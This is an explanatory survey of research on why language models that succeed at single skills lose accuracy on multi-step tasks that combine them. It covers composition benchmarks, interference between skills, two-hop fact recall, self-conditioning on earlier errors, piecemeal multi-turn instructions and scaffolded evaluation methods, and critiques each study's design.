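Most real tasks have more than two steps. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, from August 2026, introduced Skill²-Bench, a set of 300 tasks with 2 to 10 steps each. The tasks draw on 558 skills from nine areas, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Consecutive steps always come from different areas. In one example, the model finds the cheapest suitable flight and hotel in a table, works out the remaining budget, plans a day of conference sessions and eventually writes an email to a manager about the trip.

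The researchers tested 12 models in two ways. They asked for each step as a question of its own, and they also gave the whole task in a single prompt and had the model answer every step in order. The scores in both cases are averages per step, so a combined score of 70% does not mean that a model finished 70% of the tasks. These are the results, in percent, for six of the models. The averages cover coding, logic, mathematics, planning and science:

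| Model | Average alone | Average combined | Planning alone | Planning combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 76.3 | 88.4 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.7 | 26.0 | 22.2 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 15.8 | 20.2 | 5.3 |

All 12 models had a lower average on the combined tasks. GPT-5.5's average fell by 4.6 points, and more than half of that drop came from planning. Its average across the other four areas fell by only 2.3 points. Over five steps, a 4.6-point drop would lower its product baseline from about 20% to about 15%.

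In 8 of the 60 comparisons (12 models in five areas), the model did better inside the combined task. Most of these improvements are too small to mean much, such as GPT-5.5's move from 68.1% to 68.5% in coding. The two larger ones were Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 47.4% to 58.6% in logic and o4-mini's from 50.0% to 59.5% in science. Perhaps the surrounding task helped, or the rewritten questions were easier, but the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

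### A measure of how hard a switch is

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* also proposes a measure called "skill entropy" for the difficulty of moving from one skill to another. It compares a reference model's average accuracy on two skills alone with its average accuracy per step when one follows the other. The researchers add 0.1 to both figures, which keeps the result from becoming extreme when accuracy is near zero:

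skill entropy = (average accuracy alone + 0.1) / (accuracy per step together + 0.1)

Suppose the reference model is 90% accurate at one skill and 70% at the other, an average of 80%. If its accuracy per step falls to 65% when it uses them in sequence, the skill entropy is (0.80 + 0.10)/(0.65 + 0.10), or 1.2. If accuracy stayed at 80%, the skill entropy would be 1, and if accuracy rose, it would be below 1. The order of the skills matters, since going from planning to reading a table may be harder than the reverse. A whole task's skill entropy is the average over all its switches between skills.

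Skill entropy is a ratio of two accuracies, called entropy only by analogy. In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, based on the probabilities of all the possible outcomes.

The 558 skills form about 310,000 ordered pairs, too many to test. The researchers therefore estimated each pair's value by multiplying two easier measurements, one from the first skill to the second skill's whole area and one from the first skill's whole area to the second skill. This method tends to exaggerate. If every switch between two areas had a true value of 1.2, it would give 1.44. This does little harm to the benchmark, which uses the values only to sort tasks into low, medium and high. A bigger problem is that each accuracy comes from only five samples, so one answer can change it by as much as 20 points.

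The sorting still seems to reflect a real difference between tasks. When the researchers replaced the reference model, Claude Opus 4.7, with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, more than 80% of the tasks stayed at the same level. Most of the 12 models also scored lower on the high-entropy tasks than on the low-entropy ones, though often only slightly. GPT-5.5 scored 74.6% on the low-entropy tasks and 71.9% on the high-entropy ones, Qwen3-4B scored 32.4% and 26.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 43% on both.

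### What happens when a model picks the wrong skill

In the combined tasks, a model had to name the area and skill it was using before each answer, so the researchers could check whether it had recognized what the step required. In one two-step task, a small model correctly used geometry in the first step. The second step called for a long passage of creative writing, but the model gave a short number.

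The researchers found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and o4-mini failed 9% to 17% of the steps in combined tasks that they solved separately. In 31% to 62% of those failures, the model had named a skill from the wrong area. Accuracy was 63% to 79% on steps where the model named the right area and 32% to 57% where it named the wrong one.

The wrong choice may not have caused all of these failures. A confusing step may lead a model both to name the wrong skill and to get the answer wrong. The label is also an imperfect record of what the model did, since models that named the wrong area still solved a third to a half of those steps. Some of the 9% to 17% may also be due to chance, because a model can solve a question on one attempt and fail it on another. Even so, these failures suggest that strong models sometimes choose the wrong skill.

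### How much of the drop comes from combining skills

A language model rewrote the questions to fit each task's story. It had to change only the style and keep the original answer and logic, but another model was supposed to reject any step that could be solved without the previous step's answer. Most of the original questions could be solved on their own, so a faithful rewrite of them should have been rejected.

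One published example begins with a question about a right-angled triangle and continues with a puzzle about who lives in which of six houses, which can be solved without the triangle answer. In tasks like this, a lower score can't come from an earlier mistake. It might come from switching skills, from the rewriting, or from having to answer up to ten questions in one response. Long tasks that used a single skill would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment compared the combined tasks only with steps asked one at a time. The open models also had the same limit of about 16,000 tokens per response in both settings, so they may sometimes have reached it on the longer tasks.

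When steps depend on each other, an earlier mistake can lower the score for a later skill that the model used correctly. For example, a model might choose the wrong hotel, correctly subtract its price from the budget, and still get the wrong amount left over.

Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the 12 models tested in the benchmark, but it also set the difficulty scale and graded the open-ended answers. The grading doesn't affect the averages in the table, because all five areas have answers that a program can check. It could affect the overall scores, including those for low- and high-entropy tasks. In a check, Opus agreed with human graders 91% of the time on whether an answer deserved at least half marks, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a bias toward its own answers.

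### Can training on combined tasks close the gap?

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* also describes an attempt to train models to switch skills better. A small model first trained on 3,000 worked examples that labeled each answer with the skill it used. It then trained on 6,000 more tasks with reinforcement learning. Correct answers determined 70% of the reward. The other 30% depended on whether the sequence of skills the model named was about as difficult, measured by skill entropy, as the correct sequence.

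After training on combined tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on Skill²-Bench rose from 34.4% to 68.4%, and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 14.6% to 40.1%. The larger model's new score on combined tasks was higher than the 62.2% it had originally achieved on the steps alone. Training may have helped so much more here than in OMEGA because it used combined tasks from the start.

Most of the improvement didn't depend on skill entropy. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the same tasks but rewarded only correct answers, it reached 58.8%, about 24 of the 34 points gained. The reward for naming skills added the other 9.6, but this benefit depended heavily on the reward's weight. The model scored 60.8% with a weight of 10% and 55.6% with a weight of 50%, which is worse than leaving the reward out.

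The 9.6 points may also overstate the benefit. The model's official score is 68.4%, which may give some areas more weight than others. A plain average of its scores in the nine areas is about 64%, and by that measure the skill reward added only 4.6 points. The largest improvement was in creative writing, where the model graded its own answers. In the six areas with checkable answers, the average improvement over the simpler reward was 3.9 points, and in planning the model did 11 points worse than with the simpler reward.

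The reward also compares the difficulty of the two sequences, not the skills themselves, so a model that names the wrong skills can earn the full reward if the switches between them are equally hard. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that practice on combined tasks helps, but only modest evidence for this particular reward.

### Do stronger models have smaller gaps?

Models mostly do worse on combined problems than their separate scores predict, although the answer can depend on the measure. In AgentCoMa, for example, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got both steps right separately on 30.6% of the questions but solved 12.2% of the combined ones, a gap of 18 points. The model with 32 billion parameters got 91.7% and 56.7%, a gap of 35 points. The larger model does worse by this measure, but the small model's gap could not have exceeded 30.6 points because it got both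 steps right on so few questions. The small model failed at least 60% of the combined questions whose steps it could do separately, and the larger model failed at least 38%.

The trend is fairly consistent by the second measure. The gap shrank as model size increased in both families that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, and the more expensive models did better on linked maths problems. On Skill²-Bench, the three strongest models lost 6% to 7% of their average score when they had to do the steps together, while the four open models lost between 23% and 50%.

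Larger models don't reliably close the gap. Llama 3 did no better on two-step factual questions with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion, and in AgentCoMa the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better on combined questions than the 32-billion-parameter one. In a preliminary test of OpenAI and Google models, Alazraki and colleagues found that one model was 94% accurate on the commonsense steps and 98% on the arithmetic, but solved only 67% of the combined questions.

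The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. They had much smaller gaps than ordinary models on two-step factual questions, but in AgentCoMa their gaps were as large as those of ordinary models. This may be because the ordinary models in AgentCoMa also wrote out their steps, so the reasoning models had less of an advantage.

The most recent large models in these comparisons, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost an average of only 4 to 5 points per step. Planning was the exception, with losses of 11 to 14 points for all three.

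## Why would a skill that works alone fail inside a larger task?

The standard objection to isolated tests is that skills can interact and that their right use can depend on the situation. When skills interact, a model that subtracts correctly might fail to do so once the same prompt also asks it to multiply, even if the prompt names both operations and gives their order. When the right use depends on the situation, the model has the added difficulty of working out which skill the task needs next.

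Researchers can rule out a wrong choice of skill as the cause of a failure by telling the model which skills to use and in what order. Most of the combined tasks in the previous section required the model to both choose the skills and carry them out, so a low score doesn't show which part went wrong. The experiments below come closer to identifying the cause, because each changes only one or two conditions.

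### When one skill disrupts another

*When Skills Fail to Compose* describes experiments in which the model was always told which skills to apply and in what order, so any failure had to come from something other than choosing or ordering the skills. Besides the record edits described earlier, the experiments used trained blocks that make a model rearrange or change the string of digits that follows. Each block consists of 20 "embeddings", lists of numbers in the form a model uses internally to represent words.

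For example, one block makes the model move the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another makes it swap neighboring digits in pairs, which turns 66473782 into 66747328. With both blocks in front of 26647378, the model should go straight to 66747328. In the two-call version, it first outputs 66473782, and a second call applies the swap to that string. These are the average success rates on the digit tasks, in percent:

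| Model | Both skills in one call | One skill in each of two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 88.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.7 | 100.0 |

The 88.2% is lower because one block for the 7B model never learned its operation in one of three training runs. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%. The record edits show the same pattern.

The other three models in the table were almost perfect on the digit skills when tested separately, so their worst-case bound is also close to 100%. More than 90 points of the shortfall therefore can't come from the errors they made on the separate tests.

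However, the two-call version both keeps the blocks apart and lets the model write down the intermediate result. Perhaps the models couldn't apply two operations without writing anything in between.

A control experiment makes that unlikely. The digit models had already learned other operations, such as reversing a string, through ordinary training of the whole model. When the researchers paired a new block with one of these operations, median accuracy in a single call was 100% in either order on all four models. The control doesn't show whether the pairs worked because the model had learned these operations through ordinary training or because the new blocks had been trained alongside them.

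The strongest evidence that blocks interact comes from swapping one for another. The researchers retrained each skill next to the blocks it would later work with, which raised median success on the pairs to 98.0% on the smallest Qwen model. When they then replaced the partner block with another that performed the same operation and was at least 90% accurate by itself, success fell to 12.7%. On the 1.5B model, it fell from 95.3% to 0.5%. The operations, their order and the unwritten intermediate result had not changed, so the replacement block must have caused the drop. A skill profile would not reveal this problem, because both versions of the partner would have high scores.

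Position alone caused some of the failures. An empty gap of 20 positions between a block and the digits made 63 of 66 trained skills fail most of the time. Training with random filler in the gap fixed this on the smallest Qwen model, but adding a second trained block still suppressed the first skill in 73 of 81 cases. The researchers looked inside the models for a mechanism that explained the failures and didn't find one.

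It is unclear how much of this applies to an ability like subtraction. A model learns subtraction by adjusting all its parameters on text where subtraction appears alongside many other operations. Subtraction is therefore more like the familiar digit operations, which combined well, than like a separately trained block.

A further test replaced the record-editing blocks with written instructions and two worked examples. On the 7B model, when the two edits affected different parts of the record, the instructions did about as well in one call as in two for 16 of 18 pairs. The average shortfall from using one call was 3.8 points, compared with 97.8 for the trained blocks. But the instructions still interfered with each other in all six pairs where both edits changed the total and their order mattered. Ordinary requests therefore probably interfere with each other much less than these blocks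 do, at least when the requests don't affect the same thing.

### Recognizing the skills and putting them in order

In that experiment the models never had to work out which operation to use. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models work this out from made-up notation, whose meaning they had to learn from examples in the prompt. A star before two words means "give the opposites", so "Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after them means "swap", so "Sad Less" becomes "Less Sad". If "Rich Humble" has both symbols, the answer is "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each operation alone, usually with some that combined them, all in random order.

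More examples of the separate operations usually made the models worse at the combined questions. When the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy dropped by 7.5%. Adding examples of the combination itself improved accuracy.

In many of the wrong answers, the models performed only one of the operations. With more examples of opposites in the prompt, they more often gave the opposites without swapping them. They seem to have matched the question to whichever examples shared a symbol with it. In support of this, Liu and colleagues found that extra single-operation examples had little effect once the combined examples and the question used different symbols.

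Asking for intermediate steps didn't reliably solve the problem. For "Grow Respect" with both symbols, one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It then only had to swap the words to get "Disrespect Shrink". Although it could perform both operations, it also took the opposites again and answered "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues then labeled every example with the steps it illustrated and put question marks in place of the missing ones, so an example of swapping had a question mark for the first step. Given 30 examples of each operation and 2 of the combination, the 12 models averaged about 64% accuracy without written steps, 67% with them, and 73% with both the steps and the labels. Adding the labels to the written steps raised accuracy for 11 of the 12 models.

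Their mathematical analysis explains why labels could help. Suppose a task has T steps, with h possible operations at each. A learner that treats the combination as one new task must choose among h to the power T possibilities, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to T × ln(h). If the examples show each step's result and which step it belongs to, the learner can identify the steps one by one, and the number of examples it needs grows only with ln(h) + ln(T). For 100 operations and 10 steps, these expressions come to about 46 and 7. They describe how the number of examples grows for an ideal learner, not how many a real model requires.

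Llama 3.3 70B, one of the strongest of the 12 models, was the exception. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 92% with written steps alone, and the labels added nothing. Liu and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, which may have little trouble with such short puzzles. But when even strong 2026 models failed on the longer tasks of Skill²-Bench, they often named a skill from the wrong area.

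### Using a result that nobody has written down

A model can choose the right skills in the right order and still fail to pass a result from one to the next. This is clearest in questions that chain two facts, such as "When was Barack's wife born?" If the model answers without writing "Michelle" first, it has to find her name internally and then use it to recall her birth year.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts, so they knew exactly which facts it had been trained on. Every fact appeared by itself in the training data, but only some also appeared in two-step questions.

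The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already appeared in other two-step questions. It also made progress when the first fact had only appeared on its own. But when the second fact had only appeared on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could state both facts separately.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to which layers look up which facts. For the question about Barack's wife, the lower layers find Michelle, and the upper layers then have to look up her year of birth. But when the model learns "Michelle was born in 1964" as a single fact, the lower layers already find 1964, and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. Training on that fact therefore never teaches the upper layers to look up the year from an internal representation of Michelle.

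To test this explanation, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, presented as internal representations. Accuracy rose substantially on the two-step questions the model had previously got wrong, even though the training added no new two-step examples. Another version of the model ran the same layers twice, so layers that had learned to look up a fact could do so again in the second pass. This version learned to answer every type of two-step question.

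Venuto and Venuto (2026) showed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that the ordinary design can also learn to combine facts it has never seen in a two-step question. They kept the layers as they were and changed the training data, presenting each single fact a second time with a placeholder in front. This put the fact in the position it would occupy as the second step of a question. The model failed if only the facts missing from two-step questions appeared in the new format, or if the training data contained no two-step questions at all. The gap in these small models therefore comes from how they learn their facts, not from a fixed limit of their design.

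Both studies used artificial facts and models far smaller than commercial ones, but there is some evidence of the same problem in models that learned from ordinary text. Venuto and Venuto cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues, who copied an internal representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model another chance to use it. The model then correctly answered up to 66% of the two-step questions it had failed. Venuto and Venuto also cite Yang and colleagues, who found that larger models get better at the first step but hardly any better at the second.

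Once a model writes "Michelle", the name becomes part of its input, so the second lookup can start from the lowest layer, as it does when tested separately. That would explain why models did so much better on two-step facts when they wrote out their steps.

### The model's own earlier mistakes

Writing results down has a drawback, because the model then reads its own mistakes. In the running-total task described earlier, Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the model's own previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

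The growing length of the conversation could have caused the decline by itself. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong, which let them vary the number of errors without changing the number of turns.

Length did matter for the smaller models, which were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct. With the same error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. But the models, including the large ones, became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They suggest it happens because language models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

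Neither ordinary prompts to reason step by step nor instructions to recheck the total at every turn removed the effect. When told to recheck, the Gemma models did better at first but used up their available context sooner, and some of the reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only when those turns contain everything the model needs.

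The Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were an exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, these models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because the model's history contains no mistakes until then. The rapid drop in perfect runs described earlier must therefore have other causes. One was the need to keep a running total, because models also declined slowly in a simpler version that gave them each number directly, without the lookup. Self-conditioning matters more when a task gives credit for each step or when a model could still recover from an error.

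Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in records of agents' failed runs. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a benchmark of questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These are rough estimates from reading descriptions of the failures. An agent that keeps repeating an unsuccessful action may be copying its earlier behavior, or it may be unable to find a better action.

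### Information that arrives a piece at a time

In the running-total task, each turn told the model exactly what to do. People using a chatbot often start with a vague request and add details later, so the model also has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces.

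One example is a GSM8K problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he has a net gain of 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts over several messages. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say 3 hours.

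Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on around 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving math problems. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a list. These are the scores on the math problems, in percent, for five of the models:

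| Model | Original problem | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 37.4 |
| o3 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Across all models and tasks, scores dropped by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces. When the pieces were listed in a single message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the new wording accounts for little of the loss. Scores dropped even though the comparison favored the conversations. Laban and colleagues point out in the 2026 version of their paper that a model could answer after every message and receive the score of its best attempt, but had only one attempt at the complete instruction.

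The models still had the underlying skills. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's better runs with its worse ones. Scores near the top of the range fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the top and bottom of the range more than doubled. The same model could often finish a task in one run and fail it in another.

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guess missing details, and keep those guesses after the real details arrived. Longer replies contained more guesses. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two messages were enough to make the models much less reliable.

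A further experiment separates the effect of missing information from the effect of the earlier conversation. After giving the last piece of information, the user repeated everything in one message and the model tried again. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when given the same list of facts without the earlier conversation. In both cases the model had all the information at its final attempt, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers.

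Here the reasoning models did no better than the others. Both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% to 39% of their performance, and reasoning models wrote replies a third longer. The Qwen3 reasoning models did well on running totals, but that task only required them to calculate correctly despite a bad history. The models here also had to recognize when it was too early to answer.

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models in 2026 and found the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The simulated users never changed their minds, and Laban suspects losses with real users could be larger.

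Training can remove much of the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained models to wait until they had all the information before answering. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in split conversations rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training didn't require a supplied set of correct answers, because the models learned to match the responses they already gave when they received the whole instruction at once. This is further evidence that the models had lacked the ability to tell when to answer.

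### What a step-by-step format can fix

"Step by step" can mean two different things. A model may write out its own steps in a single response, or a person or program may divide the task and send each step to the model as a separate call. The effects are quite different:

| Cause of failure | The model writes out its own steps | Someone else sends each step separately |
|---|---|---|
| One skill disrupts another | Unknown for the trained blocks | Almost entirely removed for the trained blocks |
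| The model chooses the wrong skill or order | Sometimes improves, and more with labeled examples | Removed, because the sender makes the choice |
| The model can't use an unwritten result | Largely removed for two-step facts | Removed, because the result is in the text |
| Earlier mistakes lead to new ones | Remains, except in the Qwen3 reasoning models | Reduced if each call leaves out the earlier answers |
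| The model answers before it has all the information | Remains | Removed only if the sender waits for the information |

Neither format guarantees that an intermediate result is right, so a mistake in one step can still spoil the next.

Using a separate call to the model for each step removes the most causes of failure because each step is then close to an isolated test. The model's scores on individual skills become a better guide to how it will do on each step, but they don't measure how well the person or program divides the task.

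## What happens when a model is given the answers to some steps?

An evaluator can also leave a task in one piece and tell the model some of the intermediate results. If a model fails the egg problem but solves it once it knows that Janet has 9 eggs left, its trouble came before the final multiplication. Researchers call this kind of help scaffolding, a term from education for support that a teacher gives a learner and gradually withdraws. (In work on agents, the same word usually means the software that prompts a model and runs its tools.)

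An and colleagues at IBM Research built a method around this idea called Scaffolded Task Design (STaD). They conclude that performance on isolated tests "systematically overestimates a model's actual reasoning competence". The method helps find where a model gets stuck, but multiplying the isolated scores they report predicts a much lower success rate than the models achieved.

### How the method works

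A large "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits each benchmark question into steps and works out the answer to each one. It then writes new versions of the question that give away more and more of these answers, always starting from the first step. The last answer stays hidden because it would solve the problem. The egg problem has two new versions:

| Version | What the model knows | What it still has to do | k if it succeeds here first |
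|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 eggs, 3 eaten, 4 baked, $2 each | Add, subtract, multiply | 0 |
| One answer given | 16 eggs, 7 used, $2 each | Subtract, multiply | 1 |
| Two answers given | 9 eggs left, $2 each | Multiply | 2 |

If a model fails the original problem, An and colleagues test it on the other versions. Its "minimum scaffolding level", k, is the smallest number of provided answers with which it solves the problem. If it fails every version, k is −1 and they call the problem intractable for that model.

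Because a mistake by the teacher could put a wrong number into the question, the researchers kept a problem only if the teacher could solve every new version of it. This removed 11% of the problems in GSM8K, 22% in Test of Time Arithmetic (dates, durations and schedules) and 42% in Math-Hard (difficult math problems). An and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining Math-Hard problems may be easier than those removed. IBM's Granite 8B solved 36.6% of the full Math-Hard set and 46.4% of the filtered one.

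To label the steps, the researchers grouped similar questions and picked a typical one from each group. The teacher used these questions to write a list of skills, 40 for GSM8K and 20 for each of the other benchmarks, then assigned each step to one skill.

The six models tested were small (2 to 8 billion parameters) and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Granite 3.3 families. Without help, they solved 78% to 94% of the GSM8K problems, 18% to 46% of the time problems and 25% to 46% of the Math-Hard problems.

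### Where the models got stuck

The most informative results come from the time benchmark, where many problems need the same series of steps. In one problem, the model gets the hours when Brandon and Levi are each free and has to work out how many half-hour meetings they could hold, starting on the hour or half hour. It must find when both are free, list the possible meetings, count them, and write the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

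The largest group contains 65 problems of this kind, each with two steps about overlapping times, two about meeting slots and one about JSON. Another 61 problems involve converting units and calculating with durations before writing the answer in JSON. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Meetings: solved alone | Solved with help | Never solved | Durations: solved alone | Solved with help | Never solved |
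|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | 1.5 | 73.8 | 24.6 | 9.8 | 59.0 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3B | 3.1 | 75.4 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 31.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.2 | 70.8 | 23.1 | 45.9 | 52.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 6.2 | 89.2 | 4.6 | 67.2 | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 8B | 10.8 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 59.0 | 27.9 |
| Granite 8B | 10.8 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |

Qwen 3B and Granite 8B solved almost the same share of the whole time benchmark, 31.8% and 32.5%. But Qwen 3B solved more than twice as many duration problems as Granite 8B without help, and was three times as likely to fail a meeting problem even with help. This is good evidence that models with similar totals can have different weaknesses.

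When the models solved a meeting problem with help, they needed an average of 2.5 to 3.1 of the four available answers, typically both answers about overlapping times and at least one about meeting slots.

"Intractable" is too strong a word for the problems the models never solved. In the last version of a meeting problem, the model is given the number of possible meetings and only has to put it into JSON, so some of these failures may have come from the format or a confusing rewrite of the problem. An and colleagues mention trouble with the last step as one possible cause.

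They also report that Qwen 7B succeeded 22% of the time when given answers about overlapping times, and 44% of the time when also given answers about meeting slots. They take this as a sign that failures often come from interactions between skills. But the extra answers also left the model with less to do. In the separate tests, Qwen 7B got only 29% of the slot-counting steps right. If errors were independent, removing just one such step would more than triple its success rate (1/0.29 is about 3.4), so the doubling is easy to explain without any interaction between skills.

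### Which step is to blame?

In STaD, a "bottleneck" is the set of skills for which a model needed to be given answers before it could finish the task. Because help always starts at the first step, every bottleneck includes the early skills, whether or not the model had trouble with them.

Suppose a model can add and multiply but can't subtract. It still fails when told that Janet uses 7 eggs, but succeeds when told that 9 are left. STaD records addition and subtraction as the bottleneck, even though the model can add, and records the same for a model that can do neither. An and colleagues describe the bottleneck as the earliest point where reasoning fails, but if the model behaves consistently, k marks the last step it couldn't do.

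This makes early skills look like a bigger problem than they are. On Math-Hard, the most common bottleneck for all six models was translating a problem into algebra, which is often the first step in a solution. The raw counts also depend on how many problems use each skill. An and colleagues acknowledge that giving help cumulatively makes it harder to trace a failure to one skill.

Also, k doesn't show whether a model is weak at a skill in general or only when that skill is combined with others. In their egg example, An and colleagues say that the model can't subtract in combination with multiplication, but it might not be able to subtract at all. An evaluator would have to ask the same model for 16 − 7 separately to find out.

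Some of An and colleagues' comparisons don't match their own counts. Llama 3B and Granite 2B had similar totals on the time benchmark, and they write that Llama 3B more often needed help with single skills such as calendar arithmetic, while Granite 2B struggled with combinations. But calendar arithmetic alone was the bottleneck in 28 cases for Llama 3B and 34 for Granite 2B. One of the combinations they name, which joins relative dates, calendar arithmetic and date formats, was a bottleneck in 9 cases for Llama 3B and 4 for Granite 2B.

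The choice of teacher also somewhat affects which bottlenecks are most common. When Claude Opus 4.6 split up the time problems instead, an average of 3.7 of each model's top five bottlenecks stayed the same. For Qwen 3B, however, unit conversion fell from second place to outside the top five.

### Several chances to succeed

A model that fails a five-step problem gets four more attempts, each with the problem reworded to include the answers to some steps, and success on any one of them counts. Some of these successes might come from the rewording rather than the answers.

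To check this, An and colleagues took versions of the time problems that three models had solved with help and replaced the supplied answers with placeholders. Success fell from 100% to an average of about 12%. (The 100% was guaranteed, because they had chosen only versions that the models solved.)

The drop proves less than it seems to, because a placeholder can make a question impossible to answer. In an example from the researchers' instructions to the teacher, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The new version replaces the cost of the repairs and the 150% with his total spending, $130,000, and the increase in value, $120,000. If placeholders hide those two figures, nobody can work out his profit. A fairer control would reword the original question without removing any facts.

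Even a small effect of wording could add up over several attempts. If each new wording had an independent 12% chance of turning a failure into a success, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 40% of the time.

STaD also retests only the problems that a model got wrong, so it can't detect when help makes a right answer wrong. *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (Calais, Santos and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in both directions. The study used 3,123 questions from the Brazilian bar exam and added correct information in stages, from the facts of a case to its conclusion. A model got full credit only if it was right at every stage. Ordinary accuracy overstated the models' legal competence compared with this stricter standard, and taking a majority vote over several answers didn't remove the instability. If correct information can make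 a right answer wrong, some of the improvements in STaD may also reflect instability rather than a repaired weakness.

### Help with a single step

*Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the answers to steps at any point in a solution. The researchers collected 449 university problems in science, engineering and mathematics. A model split the instructors' solutions into steps, and people checked the results. The researchers tested the effect of giving answers on problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, including 126 of the 305 that needed no images.

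For each problem, the model received either all the steps up to a certain point or just one step. Some versions included the answers to these steps, and others gave only the questions. The original question stayed in the prompt, so this control avoids the problem that placeholders cause. The model tried each version eight times, which reduces the effect of a lucky success.

Giving the model questions with their answers consistently helped more than giving it the questions alone. A single step with its answer helped nearly as much as a whole series of steps without answers. The model therefore had more trouble getting the intermediate results right than knowing what to work out next.

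Gao and colleagues also asked the model for individual steps while showing it the original question and the correct earlier steps. It got about 80% to 90% of them right, and they conclude that weakness at single steps is not the main cause of failure. But the solutions to the failed text problems averaged about 11 steps, so the model could still average 82% to 91% if every problem contained one or two steps it couldn't do.

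Giving a model the answer to one step doesn't isolate a single skill either, because an answer from late in a solution can make earlier steps unnecessary. A model that is told Janet has 9 eggs left can skip both the subtraction and the earlier step of adding 3 and 4.

### Were the isolated scores too high?

The average isolated scores that An and colleagues report, combined with the typical number of steps, give a rough product baseline to compare with success on whole problems:

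| Model and benchmark | Average isolated skill accuracy | Average number of steps | Product baseline | Whole problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, GSM8K | 62% | 3.9 | 15% | 83% |
| Qwen 3B, GSM8K | 74% | 3.9 | 31% | 80% |
| Granite 8B, GSM8K | 76% | 3.9 | 34% | 91% |
| Qwen 3B, time | 34% | 4.6 | 1% | 32% |
| Granite 8B, time | 39% | 4.6 | 1% | 32% |
| Granite 8B, Math-Hard | 43% | 5.5 | 1% | 46% |

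These baselines are approximate because the averages give equal weight to the 15 most common skills and the problems vary in length. But the differences are much too large to be explained by that. Even if every GSM8K problem took only two steps, the baseline for Granite 2B would be 38%, less than half its actual score.

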